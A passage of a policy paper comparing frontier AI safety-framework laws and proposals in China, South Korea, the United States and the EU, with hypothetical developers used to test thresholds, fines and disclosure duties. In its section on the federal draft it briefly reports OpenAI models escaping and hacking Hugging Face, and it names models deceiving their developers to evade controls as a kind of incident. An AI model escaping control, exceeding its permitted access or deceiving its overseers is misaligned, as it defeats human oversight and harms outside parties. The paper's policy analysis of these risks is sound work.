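China's official guidance addresses catastrophic risks from AI. The national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. The government's AI Safety Governance Framework covers weapons of mass destruction and loss of human control, but it is non-binding guidance for the whole industry, not a company's own safety framework. Separate guidelines sort AI incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity so that companies know how to respond after one occurs.

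The closest Chinese equivalent to a Western safety framework came from outside government. In July 2025, the non-profit Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework for other developers to copy. A model that approaches a "yellow line" threshold needs stronger safeguards and more oversight before work continues, and one that crosses a "red line" can face limits on further development or release. One red line for biology is "lowering barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful biological agents". The framework pairs this red line with two standard tests, WMDP-Bio and LAB-Bench. It recommends predicting a model's capabilities before training it.

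That red line is much less precise than Larkfield's twofold rule, since almost any competent biology tutor lowers some barrier. A company that adopted it would still have to decide how much lowering to allow. The document is also a template, so a company can ignore it without breaking a promise.

Seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, also made a joint pledge in December 2024 to assess models before release and keep testing them afterwards. Five more signed an updated version in July 2025, which also covers the misuse of AI in "frontier fields". DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and cyberattacks, without publishing the results. A government-affiliated institute, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, examined fifteen code-writing models from Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family and rated two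 as high risk. One of its concerns was how often people without expertise could get complete attack code, which is close to what Larkfield measures with its volunteers.

*Frontier Safety Policies* proposes that Chinese regulators make such tests compulsory and require developers to maintain frameworks. It argues that a framework would fit into China's existing system. The country's emergency law divides emergency work into prevention, monitoring, response and recovery. Choosing thresholds and safeguards in advance falls under prevention, and regular testing under monitoring. The paper also takes the numerical criteria in the national standard as a sign that regulators are willing to set standards based on what a model can do.

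The first point is persuasive, but the second is less so. A regulator comfortable with counting how often a chatbot gives a forbidden answer may still hesitate to measure how much the chatbot would help someone build a weapon, which is far harder. The paper is by university researchers in China, Britain and the United States and is not a statement of Chinese government policy. If Beijing did adopt the idea, it might well have companies file their frameworks with the regulator, as they already do with their models, without publishing them.

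### South Korea's reports to a ministry

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Article 32 applies to AI systems trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, a threshold set by decree that matches the one in the American state laws. The developer must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and send the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT.

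These are management rules in Coglianese and Lazer's sense, and a company would struggle to follow them without writing some kind of plan. But Article 32 does not require the plan to contain risk thresholds or the company to publish anything. Larkfield would report to the ministry on how it had handled its risks, but a reader in Seoul would have no way to learn of the twofold rule. The penalties are also small. A company that ignores an official order to correct a violation faces a fine of up to 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing fines.

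Naver's framework, the only one from a Korean company on METR's list, therefore still rests on its Seoul promise.

### Two federal texts in the United States

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Four other members joined them in releasing the 269-page text, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft's first title would require large frontier developers to write, publish and follow a framework, in almost the same words as California's law.

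The sponsors turned that title into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, seven weeks later. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) shows how much they changed:

| | Discussion draft, June 2026 | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must publish a framework | Developers of a model above 10^26 operations whose group has over $500 million in yearly revenue | Developers of such a model with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years |
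| Federal standards for the framework | The Commerce Department may set them | The department has 180 days to set minimum requirements |
| Check on compliance | Every six months, by a federally licensed auditor | Every year, by an independent auditor |
| Check on whether the safeguards are adequate | By the same auditor, for all large developers | By a licensed assessor, only for developers with over $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending |
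| Who reads the audit | The federal government, and state attorneys general who opt in | The same officials, and the public in redacted form |
| State laws | No state may specifically regulate the development of AI models | No state may add duties on frontier AI transparency, audits or incident reporting |

Both texts would go beyond the three state laws by having someone outside the company judge whether its safeguards are good enough. An Illinois auditor would check only whether Larkfield had followed its twofold rule, while a federal assessor would also judge whether a twofold trigger was adequate.

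However, the standard for "adequate" mitigation is weaker than it sounds. Both texts accept mitigation if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so the more useful a model is, the more danger they allow. For example, if a model promises $30 billion in benefits and carries a 1% chance of a catastrophe costing $2 trillion, the expected loss is $20 billion. The model passes on a plain comparison, although few people would board an aircraft with a 1% chance of crashing.

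In the June draft, a company could also fail the assessment without breaking the law. The audit section fines developers for not hiring an auditor, not giving it access, not keeping records or not filing honest reports. If the auditor found Larkfield's safeguards inadequate, Larkfield would have to describe its corrective action, "if any". The department could write rules on when corrective action is mandatory, but the draft sets no fine for breaking them. This supports ARI's claim that no law or proposal required safety practices to address the risks adequately. The FRONTIER Act comes closer because a framework that fell short of the federal minimum would violate it, though how much closer depends on requirements that have not yet been written.

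Two smaller features of the draft would have weakened the framework duty. California lists the application of mitigations as a separate matter for the framework to describe. The draft lists ten matters too but omits this one, apparently by mistake, since it still refers to "such mitigation". The draft also bans false statements only when a developer makes them knowingly in a model report, so it would not cover a misleading press release about the framework.

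The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that the draft's incident rules would have been broader than the state laws in some respects and narrower in others. The draft's definition of an incident includes any loss of control of a model and any failure of its safeguards, even without actual harm, but leaves out models that deceive their developers to get around controls. Developers would have had 15 days to report, as in California, rather than the 72 hours allowed in New York and Illinois. OpenAI would probably have had to report its models' escape and their hack of Hugging Face.

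### Three years without state laws

The draft's preemption clause would take effect as soon as the president signed the bill, but companies would have a year to publish their frameworks. If the bill had become law on 1 January 2027, California would have had to stop enforcing its framework duty that day, and the federal duty would have started by 1 January 2028. In between, companies could have ignored their own frameworks without breaking any frontier AI law. The federal duty and the preemption would have expired on 1 January 2030 unless Congress renewed them.

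It is also unclear how much state law the clause would have displaced. The clause covers the "development" of models, which includes deciding before release whether a model is safe enough, but does not affect rules that apply upon or after release. It would almost certainly have displaced the duty to publish a safety framework. California could have argued that its requirement for model reports would survive, since the reports are due on the day of release. The Future of Privacy Forum expected the largest effect on the three frontier laws but warned that many other state AI laws do not separate development from deployment as clearly.

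Trahan's office says in its *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) that the draft would "elevate leading state-level transparency, auditing, and whistleblower anti-retaliation laws" to national standards. State attorneys general could sue to enforce the federal act. The advocacy group Public Knowledge opposed the draft in June, but Capitol Releases reported that the group endorsed the FRONTIER Act after the sponsors narrowed its preemption of state law.

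It is also unclear whether the newer clause would displace state laws already in force. The summary describes it as a ban on "new substantive obligations", which might spare those laws, but then names the California, New York and Illinois laws as its targets. The summary mentions no expiry date. If the clause does displace those laws, some companies would no longer need a safety framework. For example, a developer with $600 million in revenue that had spent $800 million on AI over three years would need one under state law but not under the federal act. A start-up with $60 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending would need one only under the federal act.

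Neither text had become law by early December 2026. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records that the bill was introduced and sent to two House committees on 23 July, and it had gone no further by September. That month, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that Congress had no consensus and that the president still opposed regulation. A bill that has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 must be reintroduced in the next one.

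### The federal challenge to state laws

The White House has tried to limit state AI laws without waiting for a federal law to replace them. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. That December, according to CSIS, the White House used an executive order to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to restrict federal funding for states with "onerous" ones. In March 2026, the administration asked Congress for a light national law that would override state AI laws.

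An executive order generally cannot displace a state law without an act of Congress, and this one does not seem to have deterred the states much. New York finished amending its law in March 2026, and Illinois enacted a stricter one in July.

The administration has also intervened directly in releases. After Anthropic's Mythos model proved able to find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own, the White House considered a compulsory review before release. In June it settled for a voluntary scheme that gives the government early access to new models. Ten days after the date on the Obernolte-Trahan text, the government issued an export control directive that barred people who were not US citizens from using Mythos and its sibling Fable. It later lifted the restrictions without explaining why or what had changed, according to Third Way's *Check Before Launch*. By August, ARI wrote that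 the administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria".

The federal government already has more influence over some releases than any state does, but companies cannot tell in advance what will prompt it to intervene. The FRONTIER Act would create a legal process for intervening. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, for 45 days on a preliminary finding and for 90 days at a time on a full one. The Secretary would have to state the reasons for the order and the conditions for lifting it, and the company could challenge it in court. This would be the only way for a federal official to restrict a model on those grounds, though export controls imposed for other reasons would presumably remain available.

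### Should governments set the danger levels?

Third Way, a centrist think tank, wants a mandatory federal review of frontier models before release. ARI would keep the published frameworks but hold them to federal minimum standards. Both proposals would move the central decision, how much danger is acceptable, from the company to the government.

Without a level set by government, companies can treat the same result differently. If Larkfield acts when a model makes volunteers twice as successful, and its rival acts only at ten times, then a model that makes them five times as successful is too dangerous for Larkfield to sell but fit for its rival to release. Publishing the two levels reveals the difference but doesn't remove it. ARI adds that in the past two years all three leading developers have retreated from their own promises or found ways around them, with no outside standard to stop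 them. A level set by government would also assure Larkfield that its competitors faced the same rule. Anthropic said it lacked that assurance when it dropped its promise to pause.

One objection to government-set thresholds is that governments would have less information than the companies running the tests. Even Anthropic could not tell from its ambiguous biology results whether a model had crossed the company's own threshold. Officials could also use the power to declare a model too dangerous to favour one company over another, and this summer's unexplained restrictions do little to ease that concern. Agreeing on a numerical threshold between countries would be harder still. The governments that promised in Seoul to work on common thresholds had produced none by the Paris summit nine months later.

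A government could describe the hazard and leave the test to the company. It might define a level at which a model "enables a person without training to produce a known biological weapon" and let Larkfield show how it measures that with volunteers. This would stop Larkfield's rival from choosing a level at which amateurs already succeed, without fixing a particular test in law. The EU's Code already does something similar for security by describing the attackers a company must be able to keep out. The June draft allowed for such definitions by permitting rules on "thresholds, methodologies, and other considerations", and the FRONTIER Act's minimum requirements could do the same.

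### Two proposals that could cross borders

Anthropic's 2025 transparency proposal, meant for state, federal or international use, would require developers to publish their safety frameworks. It was one of the lightest of the nine texts that CSIS compared, and the only one without security measures such as protection for model weights. CSIS found the omission surprising, given how valuable the weights are. If a country adopted the proposal unchanged, a company's published framework would not have to explain how it protects its weights from theft.

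Anthropic (2026) followed it in June with a longer policy framework, written mainly for the US federal government. Anthropic invites other countries to adapt the recommendations to their own capacity and legal authority, so the framework is more a source of ideas than a text for all countries to adopt.

Britain wants governments to agree on principles first. On 30 November 2026, in *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI*, the UK Prime Minister's Office announced that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The proposal does not include a duty to publish a framework, though negotiators could expand "disclosure of risks" into one.

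The G20 is a helpful forum because it includes most of the governments that matter for frontier AI, among them the United States, China, South Korea and the EU. The United Arab Emirates, home to two Seoul signatories, is not a member. But G20 declarations are not binding, and Britain has no frontier AI law to offer as a model. *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Andy Burnham indicated that international principles should come before a British bill, although a parliamentary committee had called for a bill in September. Other governments may reasonably ask why they should legislate first.

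### Treaty, parallel laws or mutual recognition

A treaty would set the most durable minimum, because a government that joined could not quietly repeal its law when a competitor pulled ahead, but it would also take the longest. The shipping code took nine years to become binding, even though there was already a treaty that could be amended to include it. An AI treaty would need a two-thirds vote in the US Senate, and it would have to reconcile countries where companies inform the public with countries where they inform a ministry. Negotiators would be tempted to let each country choose between the two, but a treaty that let companies file their frameworks instead of publishing them would leave Chinese and Korean practice largely unchanged.

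Parallel national laws need no negotiation, and they are already spreading. Bills in Michigan and Massachusetts follow the pattern of the three state laws. A company can also meet several such laws with one document. OpenAI's legal framework serves both California and the EU, and METR (2025) published a sample framework based mainly on the EU's Code and, to a lesser extent, on California's law. METR warns that the sample may not fully comply with either and does not consider it state of the art, but a lawyer in a third country could already use it as a starting point.

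New York's law also covers some companies whose own governments don't require a safety framework. Its registration rule applies to any large developer that operates a frontier model even partly in the state, so a Chinese company above the thresholds would need a framework to do business there. The law would be much harder to apply to a company that has no American business and posts its model's weights for anyone to download, as several Chinese developers do.

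The weakness of parallel laws is that no country has promised the others to keep its own. Congress could replace three permanent state laws with a federal one that lasts three years, as the June draft proposed, and no other country would have grounds to object. A foreign law that may be gone by the next election does little to reassure a government that worries about losing its AI companies.

Under mutual recognition, each country would accept a framework that satisfied another's law. This would spare companies duplicate paperwork, but existing laws allow very little of it. California and New York let a developer follow an equivalent federal rule instead of their own only for incident reports. If Congress passed a framework law without preemption, a company would still need a framework that met each state's rules. Illinois would accept an equivalent federal standard for its whole act if the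 standard required comparable audits. None of the three states recognises a foreign law.

There is good reason to be careful about recognizing other countries' frameworks. If Illinois accepted any framework that was lawful in South Korea, Larkfield could comply in Illinois with a report that the public never sees. Shipowners found a similar loophole by registering their ships in countries with lenient rules. Recognition is safe only between countries whose rules are already about equally strict, so it can reduce the cost of meeting an international minimum but cannot establish one.

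Governments will most likely pass parallel laws first, and those with the most similar laws will later recognize each other's rules. A treaty would follow only if the major governments came to want one. California and the EU would be natural candidates for a first recognition agreement, since several companies already write frameworks for both. They would still have to agree on whether the public sees the whole framework or a summary.

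## What the rules share and where they differ

Governments will most likely begin with parallel national laws, so the next country to write one needs to know which duties the existing texts share. The table compares the Seoul commitments (archived by AGORA) with the EU's Code (Samwald and colleagues), *California Senate Bill 53* (AGORA, 2025), and the acts of the New York State Legislature and the Illinois General Assembly.

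| Question | Seoul | EU | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whom does it cover? | The twenty companies that signed | Developers of models above 10^25 operations, or of models the Commission designates. The framework binds those that signed the Code. | Developers of models above 10^26 operations whose group has over $500 million in revenue | As California, for models with some link to the state | As California, from 2028 |
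| Contents: thresholds | Set the level at which a risk is intolerable, explain the choice and give examples | Set measurable tiers for four named risks and justify them | Describe the approach to setting and assessing thresholds | Describe in detail how the company handles this | As California |
| Contents: mitigations | Explain how the company will choose and apply them | Outline those that each tier calls for | Describe the approach to applying them | Describe in detail how the company handles this | As California |
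| Contents: governance procedures | Assign roles, responsibilities and resources | Show who holds each of four responsibilities | Describe the approach to making sure staff follow the framework | Describe in detail how the company handles this | As California |
| Who sees it? | The public, except for risky or commercially sensitive details | The AI Office in full, and the public in summary where "necessary" | The public, with redactions | The public, with redactions | The public, with redactions, and the auditor in full |
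| Who checks it? | Only the company, unless it involves others | The AI Office | The Attorney General, who can sue | The Attorney General, who can sue, and an office that can write rules | A yearly auditor, and the Attorney General, who can sue |
| What stops the company from lowering it? | A promise to announce changes with reasons | The AI Office receives each new version with reasons, and the framework must stay "state-of-the-art" | A duty to publish the new version with reasons within 30 days | As California | As California |

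### The common core

All five texts cover thresholds, mitigations and governance procedures, but the duties they set out differ. The Seoul and EU texts call for a company to set thresholds, while the three state texts call for it to describe how it sets them. A common core can include only the weaker duty, which is to describe the process.

Every text also covers the security of unreleased model weights and the role of outsiders. Seoul gives weight security as an example of a mitigation, while the states list it separately. On outsiders, Seoul signatories explain how, "if at all", they take part in assessing risks, the Code requires a company to describe whether outside input affects its decisions, and the states ask about the use of third parties.

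Each text also expects the company to do what its framework describes, although only the state acts make a breach of the framework an offence in itself. A draft clause built from these elements could read:

> A developer that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, and whose group had over $500 million in revenue in the preceding calendar year, must write and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe how the developer sets thresholds for severe risks, applies mitigations, secures unreleased model weights and assigns responsibility within the company, and whether and how it involves outsiders in assessing risk. The developer must publish at least a summary of the framework and give reasons for any material change. It may withhold details that would endanger safety or reveal sensitive commercial information.

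The clause goes beyond the strict overlap between the rules in one place. The Code requires a public summary only where one is necessary to deal with the risk. The clause omits that condition, because with it there would hardly be a duty to publish. The clause also sets no fine, because the Seoul commitments have none, so each country would have to set its own.

A similar clause could cover model reports. Seoul signatories promised to report publicly on what their models can and cannot do, and the other four texts require a report on each new model, at least from the largest developers. Without such reports, a reader would know Larkfield's twofold rule but have no test results to compare with it.

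### What each jurisdiction would lose

The minimum would weaken a jurisdiction's rules only if the jurisdiction later cut them back to that level, or if a U.S. federal law barred states from exceeding it.

The core cannot include the Seoul signatories' promise to stop if they cannot keep a model's risks below their thresholds, because no state act contains an equivalent.

The EU would lose the most. Its Code also allows a company to proceed only if it finds the risk acceptable, and the core has no such rule. Nor does the core require measurable tiers, safety margins, forecasts or outside testing. The AI Office would no longer receive the full framework, and signatories would no longer all have to address manipulation in their frameworks.

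In California, companies could replace the full framework with a summary. The state would also lose its ban on misleading statements, its whistleblower protections and its regular reports on the risks of internal use.

New York would lose the words "in detail", its register of developers and its office's power to write rules. Illinois would lose the audit and a small provision, mostly overlooked by lawyers, that requires large developers to publish their risk assessment summaries in a machine-readable format "to facilitate verification of model claims". That format would let researchers collect results from every company automatically instead of copying them from PDFs.

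### Why the texts resemble one another

CSIS compared six state bills, the Code, the Seoul commitments and Anthropic's transparency proposal. It found broad agreement on four measures for governing frontier models: a safety framework, its publication, risk assessment and risk mitigation. The nine texts differ on which businesses have duties, how large a model must be to be covered, which risks count, and how much harm makes a risk catastrophic.

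The comparison of the legal texts supports this finding, though the texts agree less on "how" than the four headings suggest. CSIS counts publication as common to all nine and accepts a summary as publication, but the Code's condition sometimes allows a signatory to publish nothing. The texts also disagree about outside evaluation, which is surely part of how to govern a model. According to CSIS, California's legislators amended SB 53 in July 2025 to add a duty to hire an outside evaluator, but removed it before the final vote.

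The rules differ on which incidents a company must report. Suppose a model carries out a cyberattack that injures nobody and causes $400 million in damage. A company that has signed the Code must normally send the AI Office a first report within five days. In the three states, the damage is well below the $1 billion threshold, so the company would probably have nothing to report unless the model had also deceived its developer.

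CSIS thinks the rules evolved together between late 2023 and 2025, rather than spreading from the EU, because many of the same people and companies worked on them. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, supported California's vetoed SB 1047 and soon afterwards chaired a working group for the EU's Code. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford was a vice-chair of another of the Code's working groups and co-wrote the expert report behind SB 53. Meta, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI commented on almost all of the texts. The compute threshold in most of the state bills comes from an executive order that President Biden issued in 2023.

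CSIS also suspects a "lock-in effect" among the states, in which other legislatures moved quickly towards California's modest law once it had passed. The wording of the acts strongly supports this. New York's list of ten matters follows California's item by item, and one of its legislative findings repeats a long sentence from California's act with "reporting" changed to "information". Illinois then borrowed from both states, keeping California's verb "approaches" and setting fines that, as Davis Wright Tremaine observes, mirror New York's.

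The nine groups of legislators and experts shared members, lobbyists and drafts, so their agreement is weaker evidence that safety frameworks are the right tool than if they had reached it separately. CSIS also notes that voices from the Global South were absent. Governments that took no part in the drafting may see the "common" core as something that the EU, a few American states and four companies worked out among themselves.

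### Three developers

Three hypothetical companies, Ames, Barrow and Calder, all sell their models in the EU and the three states. Ames and Barrow each have $300 million in yearly revenue, and Calder has $2 billion. Ames trained its largest model with 3 × 10^25 operations, while Barrow and Calder each used 2 × 10^26.

| | Ames | Barrow | Calder |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, if the company signed the Code | Framework and model report | Framework and model report | Framework and model report |
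| EU, if it did not sign | Proof by other means that it meets the Act's duties | The same | The same |
| California, and New York from January 2027 | Nothing | Basic model report | Framework and full model report |
| Illinois | Nothing | Basic model report from 2027 | Full model report from 2027, framework from 2028 |
| Draft clause | Nothing | Nothing | Framework |

The Seoul commitments do not depend on size at all. Each company would owe a framework only if it had signed.

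In the United States, Barrow must publish a basic model report, but the penalty sections of all three acts apply only to large frontier developers. If Barrow published nothing, a state could not fine it under those sections. The acts leave duties under other laws in place, and an attorney general might be able to enforce those, but the model report is close to voluntary for a company of Barrow's size.

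Small changes could move a company into another column. The state acts count computing for both the original training and later fine-tuning, so Ames would cross the threshold after slightly more than another 7 × 10^25 operations on the same model. They also count the revenue of affiliates. If Barrow belonged to a retail group with $5 billion in sales, it would have to publish a framework for the same model.

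The EU's threshold covers all three companies and may be broader than its drafters wanted. In a statement printed in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs who led the drafting wrote that they had assumed only 5 to 15 companies would be covered. They warned that hundreds of models could pass 10^25 operations within a few years, and asked the Commission to consider raising the threshold or using measures other than compute. California's AB 1 would lower that state's threshold to 10^25. A treaty that fixed either state's or the EU's number would probably be out of date before every country had ratified it.

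Outsiders also struggle to tell which rules apply to a given company. CSIS inferred from public estimates of training compute that the American thresholds would in practice cover only xAI and OpenAI. That is almost certainly too few, since Anthropic has published a framework specifically to comply with California's law. California's Department of Technology has until 1 January 2027 to make its first yearly recommendations on these definitions, and it must consider whether outsiders can verify who is covered.

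### The largest fines

For a company with $50 billion in yearly revenue, the maximum fines are:

| Rule | Maximum fine | Share of revenue | Time the company needs to earn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul | None | None | None |
| EU | $1.5 billion | 3% | 11 days |
| California, per violation | $1 million | 0.002% | Under 11 minutes |
| New York and Illinois, first violation | $1 million | 0.002% | Under 11 minutes |
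| New York and Illinois, each later violation | $3 million | 0.006% | About 32 minutes |

A developer would have to commit 1,500 separate violations in California, or 501 in New York, for its fines to reach the EU's maximum. The state acts do not explain how to count violations. A prosecutor could argue that each day a developer breaks its framework is a new violation. However, New York and Illinois set a daily fine for failing to register and not for breaking a framework, which suggests that their legislators did not intend framework violations to be counted by the day.

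The EU's maximum fine also weighs more heavily on small companies. The European Commission's *Article 101* sets that maximum at no less than €15 million, so Ames could be fined around 5% of its revenue, while the three states could not fine it at all.

These figures apply to different conduct, since the EU does not fine a company just for breaking its own framework. An infringement of the Act must also be intentional or negligent to draw a fine. Article 101 also requires the Commission to take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine, which somewhat supports the expectation that signatories will pay less.

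### Equal disclosure, unequal safety

The main objection to the draft clause is that two companies could comply with it while accepting very different risks. Suppose another large developer, Stanmore, runs Larkfield's volunteer test but sets its trigger at a tenfold result instead of a twofold one. Each group attempts 100 tasks, and the group with only a search engine finishes 12.

Larkfield's trigger is then 24 tasks. Stanmore's is 120, although there are only 100 tasks. Stanmore could release a model that helps amateurs finish 95 of them and still comply with its framework.

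Stanmore would comply with the draft clause, and almost certainly with California's act. New York regulators would expect a detailed explanation of the tenfold rule but could not demand a lower number. An Illinois auditor would correctly confirm that the company had followed its own framework. The state bans on misleading statements might apply if Stanmore advertised the trigger as a real safeguard, but not if it openly published the rule and the number of tasks.

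The EU is the only one of the four jurisdictions where an official would have good grounds to object. Stanmore would have to justify to the AI Office how its tier keeps the risk acceptable, with a margin for error, and it could not do so with a trigger that no result can reach. But the AI Office would still be judging a number that the company chose. METR, in an early template for frameworks under the Code, gives sample wording for an "unacceptable" level of cyber risk and notes that developers can customise it because the Code does not prescribe any.

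The real case of Anthropic's Mythos model shows the same dependence on the company. In April 2026 Anthropic judged the model's hacking abilities too dangerous for a public release and gave it only to vetted organisations. CSIS comments that no authority could have compelled that decision and that another company might well have decided differently. The first claim is perhaps too strong, since the US government restricted access to Mythos through export controls in June. But a duty to publish and follow a framework would have compelled the decision only if Anthropic's own framework required it.

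So the objection is right that the clause directly equalises only disclosure and leaves safety to the companies. Supporters can still argue in four ways that disclosure leads to safety indirectly.

Once both frameworks are public, anyone can see that Stanmore tolerates far more than Larkfield. Publication has already allowed comparisons between real companies. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) compares five companies' frameworks with the Code's measures, and SaferAI could score twelve frameworks only because they were public. The institute's comparison also includes DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud but lists no framework for them, and a legal duty to publish one would help most with companies like these.

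However, a reader can spot Stanmore's impossible trigger only if they know that the test has 100 tasks, and neither the draft clause nor California's act clearly requires the company to publish that number. If the two companies used different tests, even an expert might not be able to tell which was stricter.

Peer pressure might lead a company with a visibly weak framework to improve it to avoid embarrassment. There is good evidence that pressure gets companies to publish, since several did so just before the Paris summit, but little evidence that it makes their frameworks stricter. Most of the changes Zhu traced weakened or dropped commitments. Publication may even add to the pressure to weaken frameworks, because Larkfield's investors can read Stanmore's framework and ask why Larkfield is losing seven weeks of sales.

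**Evidence for later rules.** Legislators could learn from published frameworks which practices work, and later require them. This has partly happened, since the laws built on the companies' own frameworks. But the state bills mostly became narrower over time, which CSIS attributes largely to industry opposition. Legislators were learning what they could pass before they had much evidence about what made models safer. Illinois's audit and California's AB 1 are exceptions to this narrowing.

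More useful evidence may come from state reports. Starting in January 2027, California's emergency office must publish yearly anonymised reports on safety incidents, and its Attorney General must do the same for whistleblower complaints. New York's first report on incidents is due in 2028 and Illinois's by January 2029. However, the incident reports may contain very little because the states' definitions are so narrow.

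A binding framework gives a government legal grounds to act when a company breaks its promises, which the Seoul commitments never did. No government is publicly known to have enforced this duty yet, so this difference rests on the text of the laws. Companies can also protect themselves by promising less, as critics of California's law fear.

Even vigorous enforcement would affect the two companies differently. If Larkfield releases a model that scores 31 against 12 without fixing its filter, an attorney general can prove the breach from two published documents. An attorney general could not enforce Stanmore's promise, because no test result can trigger it.
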